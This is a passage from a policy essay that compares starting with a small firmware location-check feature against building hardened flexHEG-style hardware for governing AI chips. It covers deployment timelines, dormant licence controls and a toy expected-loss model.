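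The best reply is that people tend to claim more for a modest feature over time. Nvidia introduced its tracking software as a way to monitor the health of GPUs, and within a year Huang told Congress that it helped prevent smuggling. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers can create a false sense of security and delay the development of better ones. If the software shows every chip in the right country, officials may see little reason to pay for hardened hardware.

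Early use also exposes flaws, but only in the parts that people are using. Officials would learn a lot about slow networks and unanswered signals from a year of location checks, but they wouldn't learn whether a mesh around a chip keeps out a probe. This argument for starting small is strongest for parts that both approaches share, such as identity keys, signed firmware and the process for distributing updates. It is better to discover a broken update process while running simple location checks than once a treaty depends on it.

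Rules and institutions might carry over too. Ansari wants governments to start coordinating now on chip registries, identity checks for cloud customers and hardware security specifications, so that the institutions exist when stronger mechanisms are ready. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 took a step in this direction by calling for reports on large training runs and identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari still considers it a useful precedent because it showed that a government could administer such reporting.

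That is a generous reading of an order that lasted 15 months. Ansari acknowledges that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate when companies had a reason to lie. The order also shows that a new president can easily cancel an institution, whereas a feature built into a chip stays there when the president changes.

Ansari also likens a gradual approach to nuclear arms control, saying that arms control began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and later expanded into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries did set up a hotline in 1963, but they didn't agree to limit their own missiles until 1972, four years after the treaty opened for signature. This history supports starting with whatever agreement is possible, but it doesn't show that the smaller agreement has to come first.

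### How a small start could backfire

If an attacker can defeat the first feature cheaply, opponents will cite that failure whenever anyone proposes a second. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that monitoring that isn't secured in the hardware itself is open to "numerous low-cost methods" of tampering.

But one failure doesn't necessarily discredit the whole idea. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed publicly, and a few years later members of Congress were still asking the company for location checks. Nvidia had never promised a government that the limit would work, though, so a failed export control would be more embarrassing, particularly if officials had approved sales because of it.

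A small step may also look like the first of many. Critics saw this happen with digital rights management (DRM), the locks that media companies use to stop people copying music and films. *DRM Wars*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes how the locks and the arguments for them were becoming detached from copyright. It predicted that companies would use the locks more widely as they became practical in more products. Rohlf considers chip controls very similar to DRM in design. Once a chip can check a signed licence, a government can easily put the same check to a new use, and at least one legislator, Foster, already has plans to expand the controls.

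Starting with the full scheme would not remove this worry, since buyers would immediately have to accept the most powerful mechanism, along with firmware that could change its rules. A better answer is for governments to publish a list of possible later steps and the conditions for each. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, describe licensing as something governments might choose in future if the risks from AI warrant it, or when they deal with less trusted actors. Some buyers would still refuse the first step after seeing such a list, but nobody could fairly say that the government had misled them.

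Another danger is settling standards too early. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers have already recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. But according to Ansari, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it would also grow tenfold in about 20 months.

A legislature can plan for this. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise such limits. Cryptography built into silicon is harder to change, so premature standards are a greater risk for the full scheme than for a feature in firmware. Still, some choices made for a small feature would be hard to undo. If auditors in 30 countries built their procedures around certificates that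 lead back to Nvidia, other chipmakers and governments would probably have to work within that arrangement.

### Why some would begin with the hardware

IFP favours a design like flexHEG, with optional enforcement. Developers could then prove facts about a model without handing it over, such as that it had passed a safety evaluation. Cryptography alone could in principle do this, but IFP says it remains "egregiously expensive" for AI because of the amount of data involved.

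The main reason to start on hardware early is that it takes a long time to develop and deploy. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for development alone, and Ansari adds another four years for deployment.

Deployment takes so long because old chips keep working. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and nobody retired any, unsecured chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total four years after factories switched to secured ones. But their number wouldn't have fallen, and somebody could still gather them for a training run.

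Meanwhile, governments may lose the power to insist on new features as chipmaking spreads. Ansari sketches a pessimistic scenario in which that power has largely gone by about 2032 and an optimistic one in which it lasts until about 2036. Adding up the development and deployment times gives these dates for widespread use:

| Serious work begins | If development takes 18 months | If development takes four years |
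|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Mid-2032 | Start of 2035 |
| Start of 2029 | Mid-2034 | Start of 2037 |
| Start of 2031 | Mid-2036 | Start of 2039 |

Even an immediate start would barely meet the pessimistic date, and only if development went quickly. After a two-year delay, slow development would miss the optimistic date as well. If governments spend several years on a small feature before starting the hardware work, they may never get to use what they learned.

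The table makes the window look much more certain than it is. The two closing dates are scenarios, and the studies Ansari cites disagree about how far behind China is. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Foreign pressure could also speed up China's progress. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology. A compulsory guarantee processor might well have the same effect, since any buyer who distrusted it would have a reason to want a chip without one.

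Better hardware also cannot counter every trend that limits how long chip governance can work. CNAS (2024) points out that, as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to build a model with given dangerous capabilities. Training methods that need little communication are improving too. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. If a dangerous model eventually needs only a few hundred unsecured chips, a guarantee processor in every new data-centre chip will not stop someone from building it. These trends are a reason to hurry, but they also make the hardware less useful once it arrives.

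The development period starts only when somebody funds the work. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, and engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026 there were no active flexHEG projects.

### Too much confidence, too soon

Lennart Heim, who has worked on computing power and AI policy since it was a niche subject, has warned against confidently advocating and implementing hardware-enabled mechanisms too early. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a speech to an AI policy meeting in Washington, he complained that the field still had too few "adults in the room". He wanted more people who understood the technology, analysed it rigorously and could find practical ways to introduce it within existing systems.

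His caution applies to both approaches, but more strongly to the full scheme, because a hastily designed guarantee processor could stay in data centres for as long as the chips last.

The technical doubts are substantial. In a 2024 report on these mechanisms, which Ansari quotes, RAND called for more research into whether any of them could stay secure in an adversary's possession. Supporters of the full scheme admitted in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* that they still had technical problems to solve.

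Ansari argues that legislators should not pass laws that rely on mechanisms still at the research stage as if they already existed, because such laws produce "unenforceable mandates that erode regulatory credibility". On Ansari's own ratings, this counts against requiring flexHEG or on-chip metering now, but not against requiring location checks in software.

The objection is to telling other governments or buyers that the hardware will work before anyone has tried to break it. This is not a reason to delay the research. Ansari wants governments to fund it, and engineers can settle the doubts RAND raised only by building prototypes and attacking them.

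### Building the controls in and leaving them off

CNAS suggests that governments could require the security features in the most powerful chips without restricting anyone yet. The features "need not be used immediately", so a government could keep them in reserve and respond quickly if a new danger appeared.

Building a dormant licence check into chips in advance would save the deployment time but not the development time. If chips with the check were already widespread in 2035, a government could activate it within days or weeks of a crisis. Without it, the government would have to wait about four years for new chips to spread, even if a finished design was ready.

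Buyers may nevertheless trust a dormant control less than an active one. Owners can see how often an active control causes trouble and whether the regulator renews licences fairly, but they have to guess how a future government would use a dormant one. A promise to leave the control off is weak reassurance, because the parties making it can change their minds.

There is some indirect evidence for this. In 1999 critics of Intel's serial number objected to it whether or not it was switched on. In 2025 Nvidia flatly denied to China's regulator that its chips contained a shutdown function, which it could not have done if they had contained one that was switched off. People also dislike locks that have nothing to do with governments. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, objected to hardware that requires customers' software to get permission to use features already in machines they have bought,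 calling this "a loss of control over our systems".

Governments relying on the control would also have reasons to doubt it. It would not be in routine use, so few of its faults would show up early. A hostile intelligence agency could buy the chips, find a flaw and wait to exploit it. The first large test would come when a government switched the control on in an emergency, which is the worst time to discover that it doesn't work or that it shuts down hospitals by mistake.

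One advantage of a dormant control is that nobody has abused it yet. A buyer who would refuse a chip that needed a new licence every week might accept one that needed a licence only in a clearly defined emergency. To make that limit more credible, the maker could publish the conditions for activation and build the chips so that several governments had to sign the activation order.

The control could also run in rehearsal, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Owners would see the records and could report mistakes. A year of rehearsals on a few thousand volunteers' chips would show how often the control raised false alarms, but it would show little about how well the control resisted attack. Without such rehearsals, it is likely that owners would fear a dormant control as much as an active one and that governments would know less about whether it worked.

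### Doing both at once

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doesn't choose between quick features and hardened hardware. It describes offline licensing and limits on connecting chips as "worth pursuing in parallel" with flexHEG, both to reduce risks soon and to prepare the way for stronger controls. It also cites a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, years before flexHEG could be in wide use. These are its assessments of the main technical options:

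| Mechanism | Research still needed | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Within a year | Low | Owners might bypass it or forge licences |
| Limits on connecting chips | Less than a year | Medium | Developers can spread training across separate clusters |
| Model locking, which encrypts a trained model so that it runs only where an overseer allows | One to five years | High, with secure hardware | The original developer can still misuse the model |
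| flexHEG | Several years | High | Nobody can deploy it yet |

The first two rows are probably optimistic. The estimate for offline licensing comes from Petrie's 2024 paper, and there is still no public prototype. Limits on connecting chips may soon be of little use because DeepMind researchers have shown, as the paper itself notes, that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

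Even so, working on both at once makes sense as insurance. If someone breaks the firmware feature in its second year, engineers will already have spent two years on the hardware. Some of the early work would also be needed either way. CNAS says its full design would still require tracking who owns the chips and, in some places, inspections, so a registry set up for location checks could later serve the hardened chips too.

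One objection to doing both at once is that governments and companies may fund only the half that produces quick results. A minister can much more easily announce that 100,000 chips are reporting their locations than that an enclosure has survived its third year of laboratory attacks. The same few engineers at Nvidia might also have to work on both, and if the company is under pressure to deliver a tracking tool, it will assign them to that.

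CNAS suggests that academic or commercial laboratories outside the chip companies develop some of the technology, especially tamper-proof enclosures, and that chipmakers integrate it later. Under this proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would coordinate the funding and write common standards. The slower work could then continue while Nvidia concentrated on its own tool. But Nvidia itself would eventually have to redesign its products around the results.

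The two efforts also need to be somewhat independent, because a parallel plan offers insurance only if the second mechanism can survive the failure of the first. If the location check and the guarantee processor relied on the same identity key, an owner who extracted that key could undermine both.

### A toy model of repair and lost trust

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement depends on. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Let *p* be the chance that a mechanism turns out to have a serious flaw, *r* the chance that its makers can repair the flaw in chips already in use, and *L* the amount of trust lost if they can't. The expected loss is then

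*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Suppose each starting point has an even chance of a serious flaw, so *p* is 0.5. The small feature is mostly firmware and provides little assurance, so let *r* be 0.8 and *L* be 1. The full scheme is mostly hardware and other countries' security depends on it, so let *r* be 0.3 and *L* be 5.

| | *p* | *r* | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
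| Full scheme | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Small feature that nobody can repair | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small feature that nobody can repair and that discredits the whole idea | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

With these numbers the small feature does far better. To match it, the full scheme would need a chance of serious flaws below 3%, or makers who could repair 96% of such flaws. But if nobody can repair the small feature, it does worse than the full scheme once *L* exceeds 3.5. A small feature is therefore most dangerous when its makers can't repair it and officials have promised too much about what it can do. A location check that relies on a permanent key could fit this description if owners learned to extract the key.

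The value of *r* also depends on who has the chips. If trust in the mechanism depends mainly on chips held by smugglers, who won't install patches, an *r* of 0.8 is far too high, even for firmware.

Comparing the two losses is a little unfair to the full scheme, because most people who would start small also want something stronger later, and would then face the risks of both. On the numbers above, the small feature would add 0.1 to the expected loss, so it would have to make the later scheme safer by at least that much. A small reduction in the full scheme's chance of a serious flaw, from 50% to 47%, would be enough. If the small feature were impossible to repair and had an *L* of 3.5, however, its expected loss would be 1.75, and designers would have to use the experience gained from it to remove every serious flaw from the full scheme to break even.

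The model leaves out the harm caused by delay. While governments wait for the full scheme, smugglers face fewer checks, and factories continue to make chips without the new hardware. This counts against doing nothing until the full scheme is ready, and also against a small start that postpones work on the hardware by several years. The model can't be used to estimate how much either delay matters, because it measures lost trust, and a smuggled chip or a secret training run does a different kind of harm.
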